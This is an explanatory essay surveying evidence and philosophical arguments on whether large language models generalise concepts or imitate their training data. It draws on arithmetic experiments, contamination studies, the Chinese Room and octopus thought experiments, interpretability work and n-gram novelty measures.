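# Whether language models generalise concepts or imitate their training data

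## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which answer questions, write computer programs and work through mathematics. Because the models start by learning to predict human writing, a correct answer may come from a rule the model has learned, or it may closely reproduce something people had already written. The difference matters in practice because only a rule carries over to cases nobody has written about.

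### How a language model is made

Training comes in stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model a very large body of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review of training methods, writes out the quantity that this stage maximises, which in slightly simpler notation is

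J(θ) = E[ Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, xₜ for the token at position t, and E for the average over the training text. Pretraining therefore rewards only a match with the text, so a model that calculates the next token scores the same as one that recalls it. This stage produces a base model.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. The model is still trained to reproduce text, in this case the good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses a score to reward answers that people like. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, breaks it into steps: people compare answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then adjusted to make high-scoring answers more probable.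 A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, without a reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under that name. In its version, an answer receives a fixed reward if the program can confirm it and zero otherwise. A sound derivation and a lucky shortcut therefore receive the same reward if both reach the right answer. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note that a reward on the outcome arrives only at the end of the response, which makes it hard to tell which steps deserve credit.

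Olmo 3 is a useful example of the whole sequence because the Allen Institute for AI published the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by training on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The later stages are an extension to long documents, then fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR.

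### One sum, several explanations

Suppose someone asks a model for 47 + 38 and it answers 85. The model may have stored this sum from its training data. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a model with billions of parameters has room to store the sum of every pair. Or the model may have learned to carry, adding 7 and 8 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. The answer alone doesn't show which method the model used.

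A model could also do something between generalising and imitating. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) traced arithmetic in language models to a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a particular pattern of inputs and the combined effect of many neurons produces the right answer. For 47 + 38, one neuron might make answers in the eighties more likely, and another might do the same for answers that end in 5. Such a model could get many unfamiliar sums right without doing anything that resembles carrying.

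For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers searched the training data of GPT-3, an early large model, for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found 17. Wrong answers often lacked a carried 1, which suggested that the model had miscalculated. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, but it indicates that the model probably hadn't stored whole answers for sums of that size. It doesn't show whether the model was carrying digits or using a bag of heuristics.

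Follow-up questions are more informative when the explanations predict different answers to them. One option is to use longer numbers, because a model soon can't store the answer to every sum, while the carrying rule stays the same. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Every model that worked without a code tool became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits.

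The models' mistakes make it less clear that they lack a rule for addition. Of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 88 per cent came either from misaligning the two numbers or from a wrong carry next to a column that added up to 9 or 10, as did 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carrying errors largely fit a simple model in which each of these borderline carries fails independently with probability p, so that a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Accuracy would therefore fall in the same way for a system that carried correctly most of the time. Other results are harder to explain with a single rule. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because its software splits long numbers into groups of three digits, which should make no difference to addition. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*,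 tested 12 somewhat older models and found that many of them got worse at 4 to 6 digits and then better again at 8 to 10, whereas accumulating slips would make accuracy keep falling.

Bie and colleagues also let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code. The model usually wrote a short Python script, which removed most of the problem. In those cases the Python interpreter supplied the carrying rule. A language model combined with a symbolic program in this way is a hybrid system, and its score measures the two together.

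Another follow-up is to change the base. In base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, the right-hand column of 47 + 38 still adds to fifteen, but fifteen is now one nine and six ones. So one writes 6, carries 1, and gets 86, and the stored answer, 85, is wrong. The question is now an adversarial prompt, meaning one altered on purpose so that a shortcut fails and the right concept succeeds. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 and other models of the time two-digit sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. To check that a model had registered the base, they also asked it for the next number after a given one. On this and ten other altered tasks, the models mostly beat chance but did consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the same model contains both general procedures and narrow ones tied to the usual conditions. That seems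 a better starting point than assuming it must have only one or the other.

A false worked solution tests whether a model can find an error. Suppose the model is shown "7 + 8 = 15, write 5; 4 + 3 = 7; the answer is 75" and asked what went wrong. A model that has memorised the correct answer, 85, can reject 75, but it needs something like the carrying rule to find the missing 1. The task is harder when the false solution is also the familiar one. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) paired two worked solutions to 75 + 48 in base 9. One was correct and gave 134, while the other was labelled base 9 but worked in base 10, giving 123.

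No list of such questions is ever complete. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point with "quus", an invented operation that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models: any finite record of correct sums fits more than one rule. For example, plus and quus give the same answer to 47 + 38. A good follow-up question can still rule out a particular rival rule, and most of the useful evidence does this.

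The worry is also practical. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition algorithm directly into the parameters of two small Qwen models, made by Alibaba. All ten versions gave exact answers at every length in the final test, although the agent had never been able to run them beyond 12 digits. Yet according to the notes on all ten, a carry can fail to travel across a run of five to eight neighbouring columns that each add up to 9. Random test sums would rarely contain such a run.

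Correct answers also don't always show how a model reached them. Barman and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-32B an explicit step-by-step rule for addition and asked it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but executed the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. It may have used some other sound method for the other 66, but its score would be the same if it had not.

### Imitation, generalisation and degrees of novelty

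Imitation means answering by repeating or lightly adapting text, formats or solution patterns from the training data. Conceptual generalisation means applying the rule or relation behind the training examples to cases that look different and that training did not cover. Both terms describe how a model arrives at its answers, and they leave open whether it understands those answers in any of the senses philosophers have proposed.

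How much an answer tells us about either depends on how far the task lies from the training data. It helps to distinguish five degrees of novelty:

| Degree of novelty | What the task requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text | Reproducing a passage from the training data | Completing "47 + 38 =" when that line was in the data |
| Filled-in template | Putting new names and numbers into a familiar kind of problem | A story about 47 eggs and 38 eggs, after many such stories about apples |
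| New combination of known parts | Joining familiar operations in an unfamiliar way | Adding 47 and 38, writing the result in Roman numerals and reversing the letters (VXXXL) |
| Known rule under changed conditions | Keeping the procedure while an assumption changes | Adding 47 and 38 in base 9 |
| New concept | Introducing an idea that the training data lack | Inventing negative numbers to answer 38 − 47, after training on text with counting numbers only |

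A model can do well at one degree of generalisation and badly at the next. To test new combinations, linguists have built artificial datasets that withhold certain pairings of words and structures during training. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that many models based on the Transformer, the standard network design for language, now reach high accuracy on these datasets. Models have had more trouble with changed conditions. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) took two small models trained with reinforcement learning and tested them on problems whose stated rules contradicted familiar facts. The larger model's score fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent, and the smaller model's from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent.

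Templates can also mislead. Barman and colleagues rewrote a school problem about a woman who sells her leftover eggs as one about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks, keeping the formula (a − b − c) × d. On 214 such pairs, Qwen3-32B solved 91.6 per cent of the rewritten problems and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90.2 per cent. When each model had to write down the formula from the original problem and then apply it to the new quantities, the scores fell to 86.9 and 72.0 per cent respectively.

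A new concept is the hardest degree to test, partly because "new concept" is hard to define. *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (2025) proposes a formal definition, in which a new concept is a new dimension of representation that lets a system compress and explain its experience better than its old dimensions did. Negative numbers would fit this definition.

The question "does it generalise?" can't be answered without stating the degree, which depends on the training data as much as on the task. Wu and colleagues included both base 16 and base 11 because programmers use base 16 every day and almost nobody uses base 11. Sums in the two bases look equally unfamiliar to a schoolchild, but a model trained on computer code was probably trained on a great deal of base-16 arithmetic.

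### What is new to a model

The size of the training data makes this hard to judge. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the recent model of that name was pretrained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, with material collected up to March 2026. A person reading five tokens a second, day and night, would need almost 80,000 years to read it all. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) warned, when training sets were much smaller, that intuition about what such a collection is likely to contain is no longer reliable. For most commercial models, outsiders also cannot search the data.

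Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. Even exact copies are sometimes missed. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5 per cent of a set of logic puzzles word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. Reworded copies are much more common. Spiesberger and colleagues counted a training example as a "semantic duplicate" if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question, whatever the wording. They searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage data and a 1 per cent sample of its pretraining data. Every exercise in MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, had at least one duplicate, and so did 76 per cent of the harder problems from the competition site CodeForces. Standard filters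 look mainly for matching strings of characters, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates.

Training on duplicates of this kind can also raise scores on other questions from the same benchmark (a standard set of test questions), by up to 22 percentage points in experiments, while scores on related benchmarks mostly stay the same. In such cases the model has learned more than the individual answers but less than the general skill. A question is therefore not necessarily new to a model just because it was absent from the training data.

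A task is out-of-distribution if it differs in a stated way from the data a model was trained on. The difference has to be stated because several things can change at once. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) separates these changes by training small models on two-digit sums in a fixed layout, such as 49+07=056, and testing them on several kinds of new sum. One test keeps the numbers below 100 but writes them in a three-digit layout. Others use sums of three-digit numbers, first without a carry into the hundreds column (241+320=0561) and then with one (289+173=0462). If a model fails as soon as the layout changes, it has a problem with format, and the failure is little evidence about whether it can carry.

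Low error on held-out text, which developers keep back from training, shows that a model has done more than memorise its training set. But it rarely shows whether the model learned a rule or a shortcut, because held-out text comes from the same sources as the training text and so contains few of the unusual cases where the two give different results. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated this problem with an artificial language whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. The researchers gave models openings that already broke the ordering rule, such as abaa, and checked whether the completed strings still had equal counts.

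A model with ordinary training kept the counts equal 43.7 per cent of the time. Two others, which had received extra training with helpful or misleading examples, scored very differently, although all three had the same minimal error on held-out text. This is possible because the error is an average, so an opening that never occurs in the language adds nothing to it, whatever the model does with that opening, and a very rare one adds almost nothing. A model can therefore reach low error on held-out text whether or not it has learned a general rule. The ordinary model's result is still encouraging, since an untrained model scored zero and the training objective did not require the behaviour.

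Researchers have therefore looked for other kinds of evidence. Philosophical argument can clarify what would count as an answer, but it cannot measure a model. Experiments with known training data can establish that a case really was new, though usually only for small models. Vintage language models serve the same purpose because they are trained only on text from before a chosen date. Researchers can also look inside a network for the carry itself, but finding it does not show that the model uses it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, could read carries from Olmo 3's internal activity, yet swapping in activity from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 trials. Altered questions expose shortcuts, as long as the model has not misread the alteration, and unfamiliar tasks are a stronger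 test until they too become familiar. Comparing a model before and after RLHF or RLVR can show whether a training stage made new answers possible or only made existing ones more frequent. These comparisons use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Hybrid systems show what a model can achieve with a proof checker or an interpreter, but leave open how much of the result is due to the model. New results in mathematics and science offer the best assurance that nobody had written the answer down beforehand, although the method behind it may have been in print for decades.

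## Arguments about what counts as understanding

Philosophers disagree about whether always giving the right answers would be enough for a system to understand anything. Some think that understanding is just giving sensible answers in enough new situations, while others think it depends on what the system's words refer to or how it produces them. Which evidence counts depends on which view someone holds. For example, someone who thinks no program can ever understand has no reason to change their mind because of a better test score.

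### Form without meaning

The best-known argument against machine understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which responded to claims about a Yale program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could work out that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't include that detail.

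Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that they can't tell from a native speaker's answers. He has everything a program could give a computer, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

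The usual reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr Hyde and the process in his head Dr Jekyll, and argued that, given certain other conditions, Jekyll could understand Chinese even though Hyde does not. Searle thought the only reason to say so was that the process gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough was the point in dispute. That objection is fair, but Searle's own argument also depends on the inference that if the man doesn't understand Chinese,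 the process doesn't either, and McCarthy had denied this.

No behavioural test can count against Searle, because he grants that the room's answers are indistinguishable from a Chinese speaker's. Finding a general procedure inside a model wouldn't count against him either, because the rulebook could contain the same procedure. His argument therefore has little bearing on generalisation. If the rulebook includes the carrying rule, the man will add correctly in base 9 without knowing that he is adding. That would be conceptual generalisation in the sense used here, whether or not anything in the room understands. Consciousness is a further question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that someone who rejects Searle's link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program understands without being conscious, or that a robot is conscious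 without understanding language.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) gave the argument a form closer to language models. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, without ever seeing anything on land. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander is being chased by an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give useful advice because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of these debates, Millière and Buckner (2026) relate this worry to the older "grounding problem", which is that a dictionary alone can't teach anyone what words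 mean because it defines words only with other words.

Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller describe a failure that one could observe. Conversation can show whether the octopus copes with a new request, even though it can't show whether the octopus means anything by its messages. Today's chatbots readily give advice about bears and sticks, but this is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, because their training data contain far more text than two islanders could exchange, very likely including advice about bears. Some models also train on images, which the octopus never had. A convincing counterexample needs a request that someone has confirmed is new to the model.

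A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches together pieces of text based on how they have tended to combine, without reference to meaning. Whether language models work this way is an empirical question, and researchers have offered experiments with invented languages as evidence that they don't. One bad argument that they do, which Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy", is that because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, predicting tokens must be all it does. But the reward doesn't determine how the model makes its predictions, and later stages of training reward other things.

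Millière and Buckner also point out that models memorise some passages word for word, but have a limited capacity to do so and produce text that isn't in their training data. This rules out the simplest sceptical view, that models only repeat text they have seen. A more careful sceptic says that models do well on tasks close to their training examples and become unreliable on tasks further away. This view is much harder to dismiss, because small changes to the wording or structure of a task can make performance fall sharply.

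### Meaning from use

One reply to the octopus thought experiment is that much of meaning does not depend on contact with things. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022), whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, point to terms such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine". Nobody has seen a perpetual motion machine, yet the phrase is meaningful because of how it connects to ideas like energy and friction. The reply rests on conceptual role semantics, according to which a concept gets its meaning from its role in a network of inferences. People record many of these inferences when they write, and a model can learn from that record.

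On this view, a model's behaviour is evidence of whether it has a concept. If a model describes a man as a bachelor and then asks about his wife, that counts against its having the concept. It is less clear how many such mistakes a model can make and still have the concept. If meaning depends on the whole network, changing one connection could change every meaning in it. Another objection is that "bachelor" and "unmarried" often occur together in text, so a model could learn to produce one near the other without treating "unmarried" as following from "bachelor". The philosopher Ned Block's version of the theory also required the network to connect sensory input with behaviour, which a text-only model does not do in any straightforward way.

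Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argue that a model's words can refer to things in the world. They build on Saul Kripke's theory that a name refers through a chain of use that leads back to the occasion when someone first gave it. A person who has picked up the name "Feynman" and knows only that he was a physicist can still use it to talk about him. A model might do the same if it counts as a member of the community that uses the name.

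Kripke also required speakers to intend to use a name the way the people they got it from did, and it isn't clear that models have intentions. Millière and Buckner describe two responses to this problem. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of intentions because it makes the model reproduce existing usage. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement, so mechanical repetition is enough.

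These replies weaken the claim that a model's output is meaningless, but they do so by making reference very easy to achieve. A system that could only repeat sentences from its training data would refer to Feynman just as well as one that could solve new problems in physics. No behavioural test could settle whether a system refers, because two systems might print the same name when only one had the right history. Somebody could accept everything Mandelkern and Linzen say and still believe that language models only imitate.

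### What happens inside

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the classic argument that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation although only one of them was intelligent. Block imagines an enormous but finite list of every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a person types sentence A, a machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, it looks for conversations that begin A, B, C, and so on. The machine could reply sensibly throughout any hour-long conversation, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

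The obvious objection is that the list would be too large to build. Block supposes, for illustration, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation uses 100 of them. This makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. Block observes that adding this condition to the definition would concede his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the machine.

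This seems right as an argument about definitions. But actual models have limited memory, so their behaviour can rule out a lookup table. For example, a model that reliably adds numbers too long for it to have stored every sum can't be relying on one.

Block also mentions a smaller machine, which would combine a modest stock of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks". He had in mind a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father". This smaller machine is closer to what sceptics suspect language models of being, and it resembles the bag of heuristics that researchers have found in models doing arithmetic. But those heuristics together produce correct answers to new sums, which is much more than Weizenbaum's key-word rules could do.

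Block admitted that he couldn't say what kind of inner processing intelligence does require. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, try to fill that gap. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, and they distinguish three grades:

- **Conceptual understanding:** one internal feature responds to many different descriptions of the same thing.
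- **State-of-the-world understanding:** the model links features into facts and, in the best cases, updates them as a situation changes.
- **Principled understanding:** a compact procedure replaces a store of separate facts and generates the correct answer for a whole class of cases.

Researchers have found features and circuits (parts of a network that work together on a task) that appear to fit each grade. An example of the first is a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When Anthropic researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This is evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, which its responses to the bridge alone would not show.

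Millière and Buckner similarly say that, in general, an internal state must carry information about something and the model must use that information. They add that a genuine representation can be wrong. Suppose a model answers 75 to 47 + 38. If an internal signal indicated "no carry" at that moment, and switching it to "carry" changed the answer to 85, that would be good evidence that the model had misrepresented the carry. Dalton's failed swaps in Olmo 3 were a similar test.

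This position can therefore be refuted, though mainly by looking inside a model. One worry is that the standard for its highest grade is too low. A mechanical adding machine also contains a compact procedure that works for every sum within its range, and Searle used adding machines as an example of things that understand nothing. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that engineers built the procedure into the adding machine, whereas a network has to learn it from examples. On that reply, a procedure's origin matters as well as its form. The low standard is not a problem for the narrower question of whether a model applies a rule to new cases.

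Beckmann and Queloz raise a more serious difficulty themselves. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which range from recited text to general rules and run in parallel with little central control. Other mechanisms can outweigh a good circuit. For instance, some models contain a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but they are less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd, because other mechanisms respond to the content.

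Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish "crystallised" understanding, which a model acquires in training, from "fluid" understanding, which would let it find a new principle while working on a problem. Their evidence is mostly for the crystallised kind. That may be enough for applying a known rule under changed conditions, but forming a new concept would seem to need fluid understanding.

### Libraries and librarians

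Alison Gopnik, Henry Farrell and colleagues (2025) group language models with writing, print and libraries, as cultural technologies that let people draw on what others have worked out. They think the debate about whether models are intelligent agents starts from the wrong comparison. The Santa Fe Institute podcast *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 1* includes a similar comparison, in the question of whether the library of the University of California, Berkeley is smarter than a person.

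Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) ask whether language models are more like libraries or librarians. According to Millière and Buckner, the article starts from the view that a model's sentences have meaning only because they inherit it from human text, much as a photocopy inherits its meaning from the original page. Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for this view. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and invent a name for one part of it. Nobody has used that name for that part before, so the model can't have inherited the connection. To solve this, they suggest that if beliefs and intentions give the most workable explanation of a model's behaviour, then the model has them, including the intention to name something. This is a large concession, because having intentions would make a model more like a librarian.

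The cultural-technology view can mean two things. The weaker claim is that models get their content from people and are useful because they pass it on. No test result could count against this, and it is compatible with a great deal of generalisation, since students also get most of what they know from other people. The stronger claim is that models pass knowledge on without adding to it. A correct result that nobody had written down would count against this, and models have now produced several in mathematics. A defender could reply that these results only recombine published methods, but would then have to explain how most human discoveries are different.

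Block gives an example of pure transmission. A man named Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves into his game with the other, and so appears to be a genius without contributing anything. Watching more of these games wouldn't expose him, but taking away one of the grandmasters would. Tests with unfamiliar material are meant to check whether a language model is copying in a similar way, by taking away the text it could copy from.

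### The Novelty Horizon

If it were possible to prove that models cannot go beyond their training data, such tests would hardly be needed. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, offer a formal argument to that effect. Their main premise is that a model that predicts tokens can only interpolate, which is to say recombine patterns from its training data. They describe what the model has to work with by the latest date in the data, the region that the training examples cover, and the probabilities that the model has learned. A task then lies beyond the "novelty horizon" if at least one of these conditions holds:

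1. The answer falls outside the convex hull of the training examples. (For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.)
2. The task needs causal reasoning that the learned probabilities do not encode.
3. The task concerns events, theories or data that first became available after the latest date in the training data.

The definition treats "beyond the horizon" as equivalent to "cannot reliably perform" the task, so the claim that no model can reliably do anything beyond its horizon is true only because of how the term is defined. If a model did succeed reliably, the task would turn out not to have been beyond its horizon. Kimuya and colleagues also require anyone who claims that a model has crossed its horizon to show a fundamental change in the model's design, such as a built-in causal model or a link to a physics simulator, and do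 not accept better scores as enough. The argument therefore does exclude generalisation to unseen contexts by definition, and no behaviour could count against it.

Even if one drops the equivalence and treats the three conditions as predictions of failure, the first depends on how one represents a task, which Kimuya and colleagues leave open. Suppose a model has trained on sums of numbers up to 99 and is then asked for 289 + 173. If each sum is a point with the two numbers as its coordinates, this one lies far outside the hull, but if one describes the sum column by column, every pair of digits is familiar. The carrying rule gives 462 in either case. Language models also represent text in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If the data vary in that many directions, a new sample from the same source will almost always fall outside the hull of the old ones, so the condition would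 predict failure even on ordinary sentences.

The second condition assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether training on text can produce a causal rule. The third mixes two kinds of novelty. No person or machine can reliably deduce next year's election result from old newspapers, but everything needed for a proof that nobody has found yet may already be available.

To support their argument, Kimuya and colleagues asked a GPT-5.2-class model to write a program that would simulate measurements from a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage, and compared the output with real measurements. The laboratory readings departed from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms, partly because each instrument adds its own noise. The simulated readings departed by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is unrealistically small. Giving the model the full laboratory procedure did not solve the problem,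 because all the simulated voltages then stayed below 0.3 volts, where the diodes have little effect.

This failure is a good reason not to treat a model's invented data as measurements, but it is weak evidence for a universal limit. It concerns one circuit and one class of model, and a few lines of ordinary code can add independent noise to two columns of numbers. The careful sceptic's claim is more useful because it lets someone specify in advance how a new task differs from the training data and predict how far accuracy should fall.

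### Mitchell's several dimensions

In Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that language models fell short of understanding. At the time, she described its core as "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation".

By the summer of 2026, Mitchell's view was less simple. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, a Quanta Magazine interview with the mathematician Steven Strogatz, she said she wasn't sure that there is any single notion of real understanding. She now prefers to think of understanding as having several dimensions. A chatbot can write a coherent short story, for example, and then give strangely wrong answers to questions about it. Deep understanding might simply be understanding along many of these dimensions. This fits well with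 Beckmann and Queloz's motley mix, although Mitchell reaches her view by considering behaviour.

Mitchell has also become less sure how to talk about transfer. About five years earlier, she had told Strogatz that AI systems couldn't transfer their skill to other domains, but she was thinking of a program that played a single Atari game. She no longer knows how to apply that idea to a model trained on everything, especially in mathematics. Strogatz asked her about an AI model that recently solved a long-standing problem of Paul Erdős's, on distances between points, by joining two areas of mathematics in an unexpected way. Mitchell said she considers this creative. It also reminded her of an old program by Douglas Lenat, which combined mathematical ideas by the hundred and left a person to pick out the few interesting ones. She would like to know how many wrong paths the newer model took and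 how it identified the right one. A computer's success against the world chess champion in 1997 did not carry over to other fields, and she doesn't assume that success in pure mathematics will.

Mitchell asks for the kind of control experiment that psychologists use with infants and animals. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed whenever he couldn't see the questioner or the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been reading people's faces. Mitchell gives a modern counterpart, an AI system that did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer them when the researchers removed the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave away the answers.

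## Experiments where the training data are known

The control experiments Mitchell wants are much easier to run when researchers know what a model was trained on. They can check whether an answer appears in the training data, or leave certain cases out of the data and test the model on them. Researchers usually do this with openly published models or small ones they train themselves.

### New wording

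The simplest comparison is between a model's wording and that of its training data. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the training data. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) give an example with single letters as tokens in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*. Suppose the training data contain only the words "hello" and "world", and a model writes "lloyd". One of its five letters is new (y), as are two of its four pairs (oy and yd), two of its three triples (loy and oyd) and both of its four-letter runs.

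Long runs of tokens are nearly always new, meaning absent from the training data, so a model's figures need to be compared with those for human writing. Merrill and colleagues had Pythia-12B, an open model, write 500 documents, and searched for runs of tokens from them in its training data, a public collection of 334 billion tokens called the Pile. They did the same for scientific papers and Reddit posts from after the Pile's cutoff date. Among ten-token runs, 93 per cent of the model's were new, compared with 98 per cent of the human writers'. Among pairs of tokens, 8 per cent of the model's were new, compared with 5 per cent of the human writers'. Many of the copied passages were software licences and standard lines of code.

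These figures depend on the model and its settings. Larger Pythia models copied more than smaller ones, and when the researchers made Pythia-12B favour its most probable tokens more strongly, the share of new ten-token runs fell to 71 per cent. The comparison with people also depends on which human text is used. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* had found that small models produced more new long runs than people did, but its human text was the models' own test data. In the Pile, Merrill and colleagues found that a quarter of the held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data. Such overlap makes human writing look less original than it is.

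New wording is weak evidence of new ideas. A story problem with new names and numbers contains many new n-grams, but it may only be a filled-in template. Conversely, a model may have calculated "85" even though that string appears in its training data.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge phrases from New Yorker fiction and from AI-written passages. A phrase counted as creative if it was original, made sense by itself and fitted its context. When the writers judged phrases in the top quarter for n-gram novelty, they found them not creative about 91 per cent of the time. But they rated only about 7 per cent of all the phrases as original, and higher n-gram novelty did raise the odds of a phrase being creative. The measure was still wrong in both directions. One writer admired a line about the bottom of the heart, "where blood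 gathers", which had common wording. GPT-5's "whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was much more novel but didn't fit its context. In the open models' writing, though not in the human stories, phrases with more novel wording were less likely to fit their context.

### Which documents an answer depends on

Another approach is to ask which training documents made a model more likely to give a particular answer. In principle, one could delete a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changed, but doing this for millions of documents would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result instead. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a version of this formula for the influence of a document x:

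I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(x, θ) describes how the model's error on the document changes as its parameters θ change. H describes how the overall training error curves, and multiplying ∇L(x, θ) by −H⁻¹ estimates how the parameters would have shifted if the document had counted for slightly more in training. Multiplying that shift by ∇f(θ) gives the estimated change in the log-probability of the answer. A positive score means the document made the answer more probable.

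Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the world's highest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved calculating expressions like (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving an equation for x.

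The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain these low figures, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500.

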